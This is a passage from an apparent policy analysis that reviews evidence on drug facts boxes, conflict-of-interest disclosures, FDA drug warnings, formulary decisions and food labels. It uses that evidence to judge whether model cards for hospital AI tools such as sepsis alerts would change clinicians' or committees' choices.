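The most encouraging results come from drug advertisements. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, researchers at Dartmouth's medical school, designed a "drug facts box", a short table like the nutrition panel on packaged food. It lists what happened to trial patients who took a drug and to those who did not, along with the most common side effects. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, an article in the school's magazine, describes the two national randomized trials the team published in 2009.

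In one trial, 109 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with a box for each, and 122 saw the same advertisements with the standard listing of risks and side effects. The drugs had invented names but real data, and one worked much better than the other. Of the people with the boxes, 70% recognized that it was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of those without. In the other trial, which concerned two heart drugs, 72% of people with the boxes correctly identified how much one of the drugs, a statin, reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without. Of the people without boxes, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

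Better understanding carried over into choices, at least hypothetical ones. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, reports that in randomized trials, people who got the box made more informed treatment choices than people who got standard drug information.

These effects are large partly because the advertisements contained no data on how well the drugs worked, so people without a box could only guess. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a later trial of fact boxes, notes that most earlier studies did not give the control group the same content in another form, so they can't separate the benefit of the table from the benefit of the numbers in it. The evidence was also limited for a long time. A guideline on health information found only two small randomized trials of fact boxes and made no clear recommendation, according to *Efficacy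 of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The 31 source attributes included who had funded the technical work on a tool, which is a conflict-of-interest disclosure. In experiments, such disclosures have had worse results than drug boxes.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest could backfire in two ways. Listeners who knew about the conflict did not discount the biased advice as much as they should have. Advisers could also become more biased after disclosing, because they felt they had done their moral duty and because they had a reason to exaggerate if they expected listeners to discount their advice.

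An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a tool is worth $100,000 to a hospital, and an adviser with a hidden stake in it says $120,000, which the hospital believes. If the adviser has to disclose the stake, he says $140,000, and the hospital takes off 10% to reach $126,000. Its estimate is now $26,000 too high instead of $20,000, even though it knows about the conflict.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports a different problem. The researchers recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each person acting as an adviser with a stranger, who had to choose between two prize lotteries. In a pilot test, 98% of people had preferred lottery A. Some advisers got a prize only if the stranger picked lottery B, and some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing. The stranger then chose while the adviser watched.

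| | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 27 | 52 | 41 |
| Advisers who recommended the worse lottery | 7% | 77% | 88% |
| Strangers who chose the worse lottery | 7% | 42% | 76% |

Strangers who learned of the conflict trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. They reported more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. The advisers' behavior only weakly supports the 2005 finding, because the difference between 77% and 88% could easily be due to chance.

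Across six experiments, the pressure eased when the disclosure came from somebody other than the adviser, when the adviser didn't know that the stranger knew, when the stranger could change the decision later, and when the stranger decided in private. A hospital committee usually reads a model card without the vendor present and owes the developer no favor, so this pressure should matter less to hospitals than it did in Pittsburgh. Exaggeration is the bigger concern, because a developer that has listed a model's limits in a field few people open might feel freer to ignore them in its sales presentations. However, these experiments did not involve software companies.

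Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers took a blogger's conflict of interest disclosure as a sign of expertise and became easier to persuade. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about what the disclosure meant. Similarly, hospital staff who only glance at a long, technical card could become more confident in the tool without good reason.

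Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these studies are often unrealistic, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it obvious the adviser is deliberately lying. A developer that reports the most flattering of several accuracy measures isn't lying, and a reader would struggle to know how much to discount the reported figure.

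### Clinicians who learn more about a tool

Researchers first tested whether clinicians could spot a bad prediction if the software showed its reasons. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gave hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a shortage of oxygen that can have several causes. The 457 participants worked in 13 states, and each saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. About half saw the model's explanations as well as its predictions. With a standard model and explanations, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over that of clinicians working unaided. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the drop.

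Unlike an explanation of a single prediction, a model card describes the whole tool. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a model card. The researchers asked 420 American family doctors and internists to imagine using a tool called MedAssist on a 33-year-old patient. Some had to decide whether to prescribe her an antidepressant, others whether to refer her for an assessment of attention deficit disorder. Half of the descriptions of MedAssist had five sentences on what the tool did and which records it used. The other half had five extra sentences on where the developers built and trained the tool, what data they used, and its area under the curve.

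The extra sentences did not significantly change the doctors' confidence, their view of whether MedAssist improved care, their willingness to use it in their practice, or their treatment decisions. The only sign of an effect was a 0.14-point rise, on a five-point scale, in agreement with "I am confident in this decision", which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Doctors who already knew something about AI responded no differently to the extra sentences than other doctors did.

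These doctors were probably more willing to read than most. About 4% of the 10,000 invited took part. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in the trial's plan, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, that three months of emails had produced only 35 complete responses before the researchers turned to letters. The result therefore supports ONC's claim that clinicians have little use for such facts at the bedside.

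The trial is weaker evidence that the disclosed facts are useless. The researchers varied whether doctors saw the tool's accuracy figure, but not whether the figure was good or bad, and no doctor had to react to a worrying one.

Warnings change what clinicians do, though not always as intended. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) again examined respiratory failure, with 259 clinicians who decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. Each treated three patients unaided and then six with an AI model. For three of the six, the model had made at least one prediction likely to mislead. One group of clinicians saw these predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead, after confirming that it meant the model was giving no opinion.

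| On the misleading predictions | Unaided | Prediction shown | Prediction replaced by the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The message eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatment but did not reduce the extra undertreatment. Clinicians seem to have read "no opinion" as "probably not", even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and 2 points among those who had, but the groups also differed in age and profession. A limit stated on a card could be misread in the same way. If a hospital kept its sepsis alert off the maternity ward and told staff only that the alert did not apply there, some nurses might take the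 lack of alerts as reassurance.

Reassuring information has the opposite risk. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 health professionals assessed breast cancer cases with an AI tool. When the tool displayed high confidence scores, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. The sample was tiny, and the study compared successive phases of one experiment instead of randomized groups.

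Clinicians can rely too much on a tool and still gain from it overall. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of medical questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a chatbot's help. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the chatbot's correct advice 64% of the time, but those who had been right gave up their correct answer 35% of the time when its advice was wrong.

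Some information has no clear effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations. The second gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

A useful card would have to make clinicians rely more on good tools and less on bad ones. None of these experiments found that extra information about a tool had that effect.

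### A short comparison or 31 fields

The drug facts box had three advantages over the HTI-1 card. It contained few numbers, it compared each drug with going without it, and people saw it while choosing between two products. The trials did not test these features separately, so they can't show which mattered most. But Kim and colleagues' longer description, which was also short and came just before a decision, lacked a comparison and had no detectable effect.

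A facts box for the invented sepsis alert could look like this. The alert's figures come from the community hospitals listed on its card, and the figures for the hospital's current warning score are also invented.

| Among 1,000 ward patients, 60 of whom develop sepsis | Current warning score | New alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 27 | 30 |
| False alarms | 188 | 141 |

A committee member with no statistical training could see that the new alert is a modest improvement, mainly because it would interrupt nurses less often. The alert's card would have listed its sensitivity and specificity among 29 other entries. None of the card's 31 fields was for a comparison with what the hospital already used. The shorter list that the Radiological Society of North America proposed would have solved the problem of length, but it had no comparison either.

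Not every reader would have known which fields deserved attention. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) tested prototype labels for a heart device on patients. Supervision by their clinicians, regulatory approval, high performance and the device's added value raised their trust and willingness to use it the most. Whether the developer had tested the device on outside data mattered less. Tests on outside data exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model, so a hospital whose reviewers thought like these patients would have given less weight to the field most likely to reveal the problem. Reviewers with statistical training might have chosen differently.

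Placement matters as much as content. The trials showed people the boxes directly, but hospital staff had to open an HTI-1 card themselves. A generous assumption is that a card would improve its readers' understanding by 62 percentage points, as much as the heartburn boxes did. If 5% of the people involved in a decision opened it, understanding in the whole group would then rise by about 3 points.

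### Experiments on people who buy

No published experiment appears to have tested how hospital committees or purchasing staff respond to different versions of a model card, or of any other information about a predictive tool. The nearest substitutes are discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products so that researchers can work out which features drive their choices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, searched six databases up to March 2026 and found 27 such studies on AI in health care. The participants were members of the public, patients and clinicians. In 17 of the 30 situations studied, they cared most about how effective the technology was.

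One of these studies resembles a purchase decision. In von Wedel and Hagist (2022), *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, German radiologists chose between hypothetical tools that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price, and they could also choose neither. But the radiologists were told each tool's effect on quality, which a real buyer has to estimate.

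An older experiment tested people who controlled budgets, though not for software. Fahey and colleagues (1995) showed members of British health authorities, which paid for care in their areas, the results of two health programs in four formats. Members were significantly more willing to fund a program when they saw its benefit as a relative risk reduction. For example, if a program cuts deaths from 4 to 3 per 1,000 people, a seller can truthfully report either a 25% reduction in deaths or one fewer death per 1,000 people. The gap between the formats was wider for mammography, where the outcome is rarer and the relative figure makes the benefit look more impressive.

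This suggests that information can influence purchasers, and that whoever chooses its format has some control over the direction of that influence. HTI-1 gave that choice to developers. Purchasers may also ignore good information. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Better Information Better Outcomes*, which draws on interviews with health care purchasers in Britain and the United States, concluded that they valued research on effectiveness "but few use it when making health care purchasing decisions."

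### Why one person's answer says little about a committee

The doctors who considered MedAssist spent 10 to 15 minutes on the survey, received a $10 gift card and decided about a fictional patient. A hospital committee decides once for thousands of patients, and its members may have to defend the decision later. It can also postpone the choice, ask the vendor for a missing figure or order a local test, options that a multiple-choice question doesn't include. A committee therefore has more reason to read a card, and more ways to act on it, than any participant in these experiments had.

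Someone is more likely to notice a worrying entry on a card when more people read it. Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of noticing the entry. If all eight members of a committee read the card independently, at least one will notice it 57% of the time (1 − 0.9^8). If only one member reads it because the others assume a colleague has, the chance is 10%. The member who notices also has to persuade the others, who may have heard a good presentation from the vendor or may know that the alert comes free with the record system.

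Experiments on individuals therefore can't show whether disclosures would affect hospitals more or less than they affect individuals. They could underestimate the effect on a committee with a statistician and a fixed review procedure, and overestimate it on one that approves whatever the record vendor supplies. A better test would randomize hospitals, giving some committees a facts box and others the usual paperwork for the same tool, and then record what they switched on. Without such a trial, the next best evidence comes from disclosures that regulators have imposed on professionals, such as drug safety warnings, where researchers can compare what doctors prescribed before and after.

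## Field studies of drug warnings

When the FDA learns that a drug already on sale is more dangerous than doctors thought, it can post an alert, write to doctors, or put a boxed warning on the drug's label. The agency has used boxed warnings, its strongest caution, since 1979, according to *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*. Most prescriptions leave a record with a pharmacy or an insurer, so researchers can see what doctors prescribed before and after a warning without asking them. Nobody collects comparable national records on hospitals' predictive tools.

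Drug warnings are a fairly close comparison for model cards. Doctors who read drug warnings are professionals choosing on a patient's behalf, as are the people who choose a sepsis alert. Hospitals also make some drug decisions centrally, through a pharmacy and therapeutics committee. The committee keeps the formulary, the list of drugs the hospital stocks, and can drop a drug, limit it to certain patients or require a test before anyone prescribes it. A hospital has much the same choices about a predictive tool. Pedersen, Schneider and Scheckelhoff (2014), in *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings*, surveyed pharmacy directors at 1,433 American hospitals, of whom 29% replied, and concluded that these committees' policies remained an important way of improving prescribing.

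### The average effect of a warning

Dusetzina and her colleagues screened 1,432 articles for *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (2011), a systematic review they published in full the following year. They kept 49 articles, a third of them about antidepressants, and sorted the results by what the FDA had asked doctors to do. The last column below adds the part of a model card most similar to each request.

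| The FDA's request | What happened | Closest part of a model card |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor patients more closely or run laboratory tests | No large or lasting increase; repeating the advice added little | Blank fields for local test results |
| Don't prescribe the drug together with certain others | A gradual decline, mostly after more than a year or after repeated warnings | Known risks and limitations |
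| Don't prescribe it to certain patients | Use fell among those patients and among others | Out-of-scope uses |
| Be cautious in general | Anything from a large change to none | Performance figures |

ONC expected cards to lead to more local testing, but doctors largely ignored drug warnings that asked for more testing. The review also found that patients and doctors were mostly unaware of the specific recommendations, even where use of the drug had changed.

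Researchers tend to study famous warnings, so a review of published studies may exaggerate the typical effect. To avoid this, Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, used fixed criteria to select 24 advisories from Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States. For each advisory, they projected the earlier trend in prescriptions forward, measured how far actual prescriptions departed from it over 11 months, and subtracted the change in a comparison country or period without the advisory. For the 20 advisories that did not concern the dose, prescriptions fell by 5.8% on average, with a margin of error from 0.7% to 10.9%. Five of the 20 reduced prescriptions by more than 10%, and 12 reduced them by 5% or less, or not at all.

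An earlier review of British warnings reported changes of 11% to 34%. Morrow and colleagues suspected that it covered too few kinds of drug and that journals had favored striking results. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that simple before-and-after comparisons ignore existing trends and may overstate a warning's effect.

Morrow and colleagues excluded both drugs used mainly in hospitals and advisories that coincided with another intervention. Their 5.8% is therefore roughly the effect of a warning alone, which makes it a reasonable benchmark for a card that nobody follows up but a poor one for a card that a committee acts on.

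### Cisapride: a warning that doctors barely followed

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause life-threatening heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA determined that such patients should not take it and informed doctors. *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared users at three sites in the year before and the year after that warning. The share who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at one site, 30% to 28% at another, and 60% to 58% at the third.

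These figures are shares of cisapride users, so they would not reflect a fall in the total number of users. But they show that doctors did not become much better at identifying the patients at risk. To comply, a doctor had to remember the list of risky illnesses and medicines and check each patient against it, and another doctor might have prescribed the conflicting medicine.

In early 2000 the FDA told doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort and to record the patient's heart rhythm first (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). By the end of 1999 the drug had been linked to 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms, 80 of them fatal. Its maker, Janssen, then announced that it would stop marketing cisapride in the United States in July 2000 and supply it only to patients who met strict criteria (Pharmaceutical Online, 2000, *Janssen to Stop Marketing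 Cisapride*). The drug could still leave the market when the warnings failed. ONC had no such fallback for predictive tools because it didn't approve them in the first place.

### Rosiglitazone: a warning and then a committee

In May 2007, a study that pooled earlier trials reported 43% higher odds of a heart attack among patients on rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, than among those on other treatments or a placebo, and the FDA issued an alert. Over 16 months that included three FDA advisories, use of rosiglitazone in American doctors' offices fell by 60%, while use of pioglitazone, the other drug in its class, fell by 9%, according to MDedge's *Disparity Seen in Decline of Glitazone Use*.

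Much of that fall may have had little to do with official warnings. Canadian pharmacies dispensed less and less rosiglitazone from May 2007, six months before the government issued its own warning. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not establish whether that warning added to the decline.

The most useful study for judging model cards comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. *FDA Warning and Removal of Rosiglitazone From VA National Formulary* (2013) followed 95,539 veterans who were taking rosiglitazone in April 2007. VA doctors received the FDA's alert by email in May. In October, the VA's pharmacy leaders and medical advisers removed the drug from the national formulary, citing the published evidence and the VA's own study of its patients.

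| Period | Patients who stopped, per 1,000 patient-days | Approximate share of remaining patients who stopped each month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the FDA alert | 2.3 | 7% |
| After the alert | 3.9 | 11% |
| After removal from the formulary | 5.3 | 15% |

By June 2008, 87% had stopped. Removing the drug from the formulary did not force anyone to stop, since patients could choose to continue after discussing the risks with a doctor. According to the study, the formulary change had more effect than the alert because it required "a concrete action" from doctors, whereas the alert only informed them. The study can't prove this, because it had no comparison group and the FDA also warned against combining rosiglitazone with insulin in November 2007. Still, one would expect this sequence if information has some effect and a committee's decision adds to it.

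Most patients who stopped taking rosiglitazone got no replacement, and their average blood sugar, measured by the A1C test, rose by about half a percentage point. It rose by 0.12 points among those who got a replacement and stayed level among those who continued. A hospital that switches off a mediocre sepsis alert could likewise harm patients if staff have come to depend on it and nothing replaces it.

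### Antidepressants: a warning that spread

In October 2004 the FDA announced a boxed warning that antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents. It later extended the warning to young adults. In the trials behind the original warning, these were about twice as common among young people on the drugs as among those on a placebo, though no participant died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely.

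Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, reviewed 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one had measured whether doctors monitored suicidal thoughts more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less mental health care. Drug poisonings, which researchers use as a stand-in for suicide attempts, and suicide deaths then rose markedly. Soumerai and colleagues called on the FDA to reconsider the warning.

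Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, examined earlier studies that attributed suicides to the warning and judged them weak. An influential 2007 study attributed a rise in American youth suicides between 2003 and 2004 to the warning, but the warning was not issued until October 2004. A later study linked falling prescriptions to more poisonings, although prescriptions had changed by less than one percentage point. Spielmans and colleagues prefer evidence from placebo-controlled trials, which can separate a drug's effect from everything else that changes over time.

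In 2026 three scientists, two of whom had worked on the analysis behind the extension to young adults, made a similar case in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation. They wrote that between early 2005 and the end of 2007, antidepressant prescribing to young people fell by 20%, but suicide rates among 10- to 19-year-olds also fell, by 13% to 46% depending on age and sex. The steep rise in suicide rates among girls began in 2013 or 2014, after prescribing had recovered.

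The timing seriously weakens the claim that the warning caused the long rise in youth suicide. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that some young people lost care in the first few years, and the studies Soumerai and colleagues kept had to meet a higher standard than the 2007 study. The evidence so far leaves it uncertain whether the warning caused deaths.

The two sides also disagree about why older patients got fewer prescriptions. Several researchers treat this as spillover, a warning's effect on people it did not cover. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a government summary of Dusetzina's review, describes the same pattern for other drugs, with large falls among targeted patients and modest ones among patients not at risk. But the scientists in *Regulation* point out that antidepressant prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54,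 just as popular brands lost their patents and manufacturers cut promotion by about 35%, and less advertising would produce the same fall without a warning.

### Why some warnings changed prescribing

Having a good substitute helped doctors give up a drug after a warning. They could replace rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, and Dusetzina's review found that use fell faster where alternatives existed. The most recent study examined a drug with fewer good substitutes, montelukast, which doctors often prescribe for asthma when other drugs have failed. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about its psychiatric side effects. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of asthma patients starting the drug immediately fell by nearly 30%, but the number already taking it was only about 5% lower more than two years later.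 The pandemic began the same month and may have affected these results, although use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising.

The montelukast result suggests that hospitals would be slower to drop a predictive tool than to decline a new one. This matters because most hospitals already used such tools before the cards were due, so most cards described software that was already running.

Warnings may reduce prescribing more when they include explicit advice on what to prescribe. In Morrow and colleagues' sample, prescriptions fell by 11% when the regulator gave such advice and by 4% when it did not, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The earlier British review found a similar pattern, with falls of 34% after warnings that restricted a drug's use and 11% after those that only alerted doctors to a risk. A model card resembles the second kind of warning, because a hospital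 would learn from it that an alert catches half of sepsis cases but would have to decide for itself what to do.

Doctors were much less responsive to advice about which patients should not be given a drug. Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues, in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, studied warnings about bladder cancer that named the patients at greatest risk. Pioglitazone use fell substantially in both countries, but not especially among those patients. Montelukast use likewise declined across age groups and levels of severity. Doctors seem to have remembered that a drug was risky but not which patients were most at risk.

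The effects of repetition and publicity are harder to judge. Dusetzina's review found that repeated messages were more effective overall, though not for monitoring. The widely reported cases also had the most alarming findings, so it is hard to separate the effect of the news coverage from the effect of the findings.

### When a warning requires a test

Droperidol is the closest case to a hospital tool, because emergency departments routinely used it for nausea and agitation. In December 2001 the FDA added a boxed warning about dangerous heart rhythms and called for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, before treatment. Ten months later, Jacoby, Fulton and colleagues surveyed 207 people at a national emergency medicine meeting (*After the black box warning*, 2005). Nearly all knew of the warning, and 71% said they now never used droperidol.

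Few respondents had changed their minds about droperidol's safety. Among those who stopped using it, 11% cited concern for patients, 42% cited the monitoring requirements, and 42% cited their hospital's decision to drop it from the formulary. About half of respondents thought the alternatives were worse. Of those who kept using droperidol, only 12% obtained the ECG.

Richards, Weiss and colleagues, in *The Effect of the FDA Warning on the Use of Droperidol*, got similar answers from 506 emergency physicians, a quarter of those they emailed. The warning had made droperidol unavailable in 24% of their departments, and 387 of the physicians had cut back or stopped using it. At most 122 of them can have done so because their hospital no longer had the drug, so at least 265 cut back or stopped while it was still available. Both surveys rely on physicians' memories. Shortages later made it harder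 to attribute the drug's disappearance to the warning alone, and it has since been returning to many hospitals, according to Hospital Pharmacist's Letter's *Know When to Add ECG Monitoring With Droperidol*.

The testing requirement mostly discouraged use of the drug and produced few tests. Something similar could happen if a regulator required every hospital to validate a predictive tool on its own patients before switching it on. Some independent hospitals, which test their tools least, might find it easier to give up a useful alert than to evaluate it.

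### What formulary committees did

When a hospital committee removes a drug from the formulary, prescribing changes far more than it does after a warning. *Impact of removal and restriction of me-too medicines* reports that a formulary change in north-western Spain removed two of several similar blood thinners, and hospital use of them immediately fell by 67% and 73%. *Impact of a change of bronchodilator medications in a hospital drug formulary* reports that hospital use of an inhaled drug in the same part of the country fell by 95% after its removal. The committees were removing near-duplicates, so these cases show their power over prescribing but not how they respond to warnings.

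The best data on that second point come from insurers. In *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes*, Dhruva, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2017) examined how Medicare drug plans changed their coverage after ten new boxed warnings, all about death or heart risks and all for drugs with an alternative that had no boxed warning. Two years later, the plans had become stricter on average for five of the ten. For seven, most plans still covered the drug with no restriction, although Medicare let them add restrictions at any time after a new boxed warning.

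The response to warnings about rosiglitazone was also uneven. The August 2007 boxed warning about heart failure produced no significant change in coverage. After a stronger warning about heart attacks in February 2011, the share of plans that covered the drug without restriction fell from 57% to 32% within a year. The VA had already acted in 2007.

Many insurers' formulary committees did nothing after a prominent warning from a regulator, even though they employ people to read safety information and had a substitute to offer. This counts against the idea that a card will change a decision wherever a committee exists to read it. Committees can also overreact. The VA added its own safety measures for varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after early FDA communications. Prescribing fell, which may have harmed public health, though *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* could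 not separate the effect of the VA's measures from that of the FDA's warnings.

Schiff, Tripathi and colleagues (2019), in *Drug formulary decision-making*, recorded the discussions of three pharmacy and therapeutics committees and analyzed the transcripts to learn how members weighed evidence. Using the same method with hospitals' AI committees would show whether anyone brought up a card before a vote.

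### What carries over to predictive tools

Some differences between drugs and software make a card more likely to work than a drug warning. Keeping cisapride from the wrong patients took thousands of separate decisions by busy doctors. A hospital that reads that a sepsis alert doesn't suit maternity patients can turn it off once for the whole ward, and nurses don't have to remember the restriction. If committees do read cards, limits on use may be easier to enforce in software than they have been in prescribing.

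The antidepressant warning had a more credible source than model cards did. The FDA based its extension of the warning on 372 randomized trials with 99,231 adults, and reviewers classified each suicidal event without knowing which patients had taken the drug. Companies had run those trials to regulated standards, and the agency could demand the underlying data. Model cards reported the developer's own unchecked figures, so a skeptical committee had good reason to discount flattering ones.

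Cards also lacked the news value of an FDA warning, which comes out on a particular day, often with press coverage, and corrects something doctors believed. A card was in the software from the day the hospital received it and looked much the same whether the tool was good or bad. If public warnings from a regulator reduce prescribing by about 6% on average, cards that users had to open probably had less effect on individual clinicians' choices. They were more like the nutrition panel on packaged food, which also gives the maker's own figures and leaves the reader to find the bad ones.

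## Field studies of food labels

Researchers can measure how buyers respond to food labels separately from how manufacturers reformulate their products, because sales data show what buyers chose and the labels show what manufacturers put in the food. Some economists expect manufacturers to reformulate even when few buyers read the labels.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries, covering packages, menus and supermarket shelf signs. According to *Front and center* (2018), an announcement from Tufts University, which led the work, all the studies tested a labeling intervention, but many did not assign it at random, and restaurant studies often followed customers for a single meal.

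| | Results pooled | Average change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers: calories | 31 | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% |
| Buyers: total fat | 13 | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% |
| Buyers: other unhealthy options | 16 | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% |
| Buyers: vegetables | 5 | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% |
| Manufacturers: sodium in products | 4 | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% |
| Manufacturers: artificial trans fat in products | 3 | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% |

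The largest effect in the table is on manufacturers, but it comes from only three results. Labels had no significant effect on how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people ate. Manufacturers did not significantly change the calories, sugar or saturated fat in their products, though few studies looked at these. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior author, pointed out that sodium and trans fat are additives, which companies may find easier to change than the fat or calories that occur naturally in food.

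### Calorie counts on menus

Petimar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the effect of calorie menu labeling on calories purchased*, studied 104 fast-food restaurants in Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi that put calorie counts on their menus in April 2017. They had sales data on 49 million purchases over three years. The average purchase, which probably fed more than one person, came to about 1,490 calories. When the counts appeared, it fell 60 calories below the earlier trend, or about 4%. The gap then closed by 0.71 calories a week, so after a year little of it remained:

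*60 − (0.71 × 52) ≈ 23 calories*

Customers mostly responded by ordering fewer items, not lower-calorie ones, and they gradually went back to ordering almost as many as before. The study had no comparison group. When the researchers used one year of earlier sales instead of two, the initial drop was only 10 calories, which could be due to chance.

Randomized studies also point to a small effect. *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* summarizes a 2025 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. With calorie labels, a person who would otherwise choose a 600-calorie meal chooses one with 11 fewer calories (1.8%). The reviewers were confident in that figure but had little confidence in their estimate that people eat 35 fewer calories, because it came mostly from short laboratory studies.

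Diners choose again at every visit, so a food label's effect fades if they stop noticing the numbers. A model card's effect should last longer. If a hospital turned off its sepsis alert on the maternity ward after reading a card, the alert would stay off until somebody changed the setting.

The restaurants barely changed their food. Of the 47 best-selling items that stayed on the menu, 31 had the same number of calories a year later, ten had slightly more and six had fewer. The chains may have been waiting for the national labeling requirement, which took effect a month after the study ended. Petimar and colleagues cite another study of 37 chains in which menu items averaged 41 fewer calories after labeling. The Cochrane review did not assess companies' responses, so its 11-calorie estimate covers only the effect of labels on buyers.

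### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016 Chile began requiring a warning on the front of packaged foods that exceeded set limits for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereal, using the purchases of 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, the country's largest food retailer, and the nutrition facts on packages before and after the law.

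Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26% relative to cereals without one. The size of the drop depended on what shoppers had believed about the cereal before. The researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina to guess the sugar and calorie content of each cereal without seeing any warnings. Cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in calories lost about 40% of their sales and did not recover. Cereals that people already thought were high in calories lost sales for only about six months. This pattern fits the value-of-information account.

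Manufacturers reformulated their cereals to avoid the warning. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 no longer exceeded it by 2018, and eight of those were right at the limit. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit also got under it. Average sugar content fell by 11.5% and average calories by 2.8%. Prices of cereals without a warning rose by 5.5% relative to those with one.

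Sales figures alone cannot separate the two responses, because cereals reformulated with less sugar also escaped the warning and kept their customers. Barahona and colleagues built a model of how shoppers choose cereals and what it costs companies to change a recipe. They simulated the market without labels, then allowed one response at a time. The gains below are in dollars per shopper per year and account for health, price and taste. The average shopper spent about $25 a year on cereal.

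| What the simulation allows | Gain over no labels |
|---|---|
| Shoppers see the warnings; companies change nothing | $0.27 |
| Companies also change their prices | $0.25 |
| Companies also change their recipes | $0.46 |

Reformulation accounts for nearly half of the total gain. This estimate assumes that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones, which managers at the two largest cereal companies told the researchers was their goal. Reformulation raised the cost of making a cereal by about 4.4% of the average price. The health gain came from calories, not sugar. Reformulation raised the average sugar content of cereals without a warning, because more cereals landed just under the limit.

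Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies*, extended the work to all packaged food with a simpler method. They calculated the sugar and calories in people's shopping twice, first with each product's actual recipe and then with its 2016 recipe. The second calculation shows the effect of shoppers choosing different products, and the difference between the two shows the effect of companies changing their recipes. Sugar per dollar spent fell by 9% and calories per dollar by 6%, with both shoppers and companies contributing to the declines.

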